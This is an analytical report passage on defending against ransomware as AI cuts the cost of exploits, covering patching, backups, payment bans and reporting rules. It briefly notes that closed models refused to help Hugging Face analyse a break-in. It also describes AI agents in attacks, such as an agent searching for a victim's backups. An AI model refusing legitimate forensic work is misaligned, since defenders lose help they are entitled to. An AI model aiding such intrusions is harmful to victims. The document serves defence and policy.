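A company that installs updates once a month applies each fix about 15 days after its release, on average. That was often good enough when a skilled person needed weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. If an open model can do it in a day, the company is exposed for most of the delay. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* therefore recommends automatic updates wherever the risk of an outage is acceptable, and planning for many more patches over the next two years or so. Automatic updates are easy to adopt on office laptops but harder to justify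 on a machine that controls a production line, where a bad update can cost as much as an attack.

Real cases suggest that many organisations patch less often than monthly. JadePuffer's agent got in through a flaw that had been public for more than a year, and the Rhysida affiliate used a known flaw in an analytics product. Small organisations are likely to be the slowest, since they often have nobody responsible for patching. Of the Japanese victims whose size Takeda could establish, nearly 80% were smaller firms, though this doesn't prove that small firms patch late, because most firms are small. Few small firms will ever join an early-access programme. The rest benefit from one only when a supplier fixes its product and installs the fix for them.

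### Open models as defensive tools

Open-weight models help some defenders directly. When closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a break-in, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to give the model real attack commands, which can trigger the same refusals as an attacker's request. Running GLM-5.2 privately also kept the evidence inside the company.

Closed developers have tried to solve the refusal problem by vetting users. Brockman advises security teams to apply for a less restricted OpenAI model before they need it, and to practise using it on their own logs. That should work for a company with a security team. A firm that first considers this during an attack won't have approval, and it probably can't run GLM-5.2 either, so it will depend on whether the security company it calls has either model ready.

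Open models also seem good enough for much of the routine work. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on threat intelligence, the information about an attack that one victim can share with others. Because gangs reuse their methods, this information can protect the next victim. The researchers ran 49 malware samples and replayed five real attack campaigns in a controlled network. They then asked the models to pick out traces of the attacker, match the attacker's behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, remove details that identified the victim, and convert the findings into a standard file format.

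The models separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, and every model, including GLM-5.2, produced files that preserved the findings it was given. But they recovered only a fraction of the traces in the evidence, and their output included claims the evidence did not support. Vasan and colleagues concluded that an expert has to check every step.

They also surveyed 18 people who do this work at five organisations. Only three used language models for it, and 17 said the exposure of sensitive information made sharing difficult. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not need to send raw evidence to an AI company, but the reports it shares may still identify the victim. The models' success in preventing this depended on whether their instructions put privacy first.

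### Which ordinary controls matter most

The usual advice against ransomware is to require a second login check, install updates promptly, separate parts of the network and keep tested backups. Pesoli and colleagues cite two large sets of incident records that help to rank the measures against break-ins:

| How the attacker got in | Verizon, 2025 report | Mandiant, 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
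| Exploiting a flaw | 20% | 33% |
| Using stolen or abused logins | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

These records cover break-ins of all kinds, and the two companies see different victims. Logins and phishing together account for 38% of cases in one set and 30% in the other, and a second login check can stop many of those, particularly if it resists phishing. Prompt updates protect against only some of the exploited flaws. Of 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, about 29% were attacked on or before the day they were published. If attacks were spread evenly over those flaws, perfect patching would have prevented at most 14% of the break-ins in Verizon's records and 23% of those in Mandiant's.

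The AI-assisted cases support the same conclusion. A second login check blocked one of the Rhysida affiliate's attempts, while leaked passwords worked on systems without one. This evidence comes from a handful of attacks, not a controlled comparison, but it does show that the check can still work against an attacker using an AI agent.

Separating networks limits what an intruder can reach. In the 3AM attack on British schools, the attacker spent much of their effort getting from one school's account system to the next. An agent that retries every minute will get through such barriers faster than a person, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through all those on AISI's hardest range in a median of 15.4 hours. But nobody was responding to alarms on that range. On a monitored network, 15 hours would give defenders a long time to respond, so separation is much more useful when combined with good logs and a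 person who reads them. Small organisations would generally have to buy this monitoring as a service.

Backups work even when everything else has failed. After an attack like JadePuffer's first, in which nobody kept the key, backups are the only way to recover the data. If more amateurs launch attacks with agents they don't fully understand, there will probably be more cases like this.

A backup is much less useful if an intruder can delete it, and Aurora's agent searched for one victim's backup systems. At least one copy should therefore be inaccessible to the accounts that run the network, and someone should regularly test restoring from it. Even a perfect backup doesn't prevent files from being stolen.

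A small organisation with limited time would do best to start with login checks and a protected backup, because both keep working between maintenance days and don't depend on a particular fix arriving in time. Automatic updates come next, and have little downside where an occasional failed update is tolerable.

### Banning ransom payments

Policies aimed at ransom money have an advantage over rules on models because they apply whichever model the criminal used. On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban operators of critical infrastructure and public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, from paying ransoms. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will be part of a National Security Bill. It was not yet law in early December.

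A ban on ransom payments is meant to stop gangs from attacking organisations that cannot legally pay. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports doubts that this will work, because gangs take whatever victims they can get. The government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators, and a spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is covered. This objection is weaker for hospitals and councils, which any gang can recognise.

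The ban could discourage some attacks by a gang that doesn't distinguish between victims, but it would not cancel out a large fall in costs. As a rough calculation, suppose a tenth of the gang's victims are public bodies, of which 72% pay (the rate in Sophos's survey for state and local government), and 25% of the others pay. If the public bodies all stop paying, the overall payment rate falls from 29.7% to 22.5%, and the ransom the gang needs to break even rises by about a third. By comparison, the illustrative fall in the cost of an attempt from $2,000 to $50 cut that ransom by more than 97%. A gang that does distinguish between victims would move on to private companies, so the ban would protect hospitals but expose those companies to more attacks.

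A ban on ransom payments mainly hurts public bodies that have no working backups. When a gang threatens only to publish stolen files, a victim loses little by being unable to pay, because gangs often break their promises to delete the files. A hospital that cannot treat patients without a decryption key is in a much harder position, and under a ban it could stay closed for weeks. Public bodies should therefore have working backups before a ban takes effect.

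### Reporting rules in Britain and Australia

The British plan also requires medium and large organisations to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days. Earlier proposals would have required all victims to report attacks, and those outside the ban to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block a payment that broke sanctions. Under the new plan, victims disclose payments only after making them.

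Reporting should help police connect attacks by the same gang. It would also improve the evidence on whether a wave is under way, since leak sites mostly omit victims who pay. But the rule leaves out small firms, which cheap AI attacks threaten most. If gangs moved towards dental practices and small shops, the number of compulsory reports could stay flat while attacks rose. Small firms can report voluntarily, and just over 300 businesses did so in the past year. The government has set aside £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses get expert support, which would be £900 each if 100,000 of them used it.

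Australia permits ransom payments, but since May 2025 its Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report them within 72 hours. The British rule also covers attacks in which the victim refuses to pay.

Australia's published figures do not show whether its rule that ransom payments must be reported has had any effect. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that the national cyber security centre responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June 2026, up from 1,253. Cybercrime reports from the public stayed at about 82,000. Both totals mix ransomware with other crime, and the number of responses depends partly on how many cases the centre takes on. The rule was unlikely to reduce attacks by itself, and its effect would show up in the number of payments and in arrests.

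### Sanctions, police and insurers

Governments can also make ransoms harder to collect. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, which makes it illegal to pay them. Enforcement has been light. Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. A victim may not know who will receive the money, since affiliates move between brands. The abandoned check before payment would have helped with this problem.

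Cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze money that investigators trace to a gang. Losing an occasional payment, like paying higher laundering fees, only modestly raises the ransom a gang needs. Tracing matters more when it leads to an organiser's arrest, because a gang can replace a frozen payment more easily than an organiser.

Police operations can cripple a single gang, as LockBit's decline shows, but each operation now affects a smaller share of attacks because they are spread across more gangs. Police may therefore achieve more by targeting services that many gangs share, such as access brokers, launderers and hosting companies. The spread of AI agents does not obviously make those services easier to replace.

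Insurers can require a business to have login checks and tested backups before they cover it, and can refuse to reimburse ransoms. These conditions could reach many companies that no regulator inspects, though not the small firms that buy no insurance. Covering ransoms gives victims less reason to refuse to pay, because they aren't spending their own money. Insurers also hold records of which customers had which controls and how much each later lost. Publishing comparisons based on these records would give small organisations much better evidence about what to buy first than the individual cases available now.
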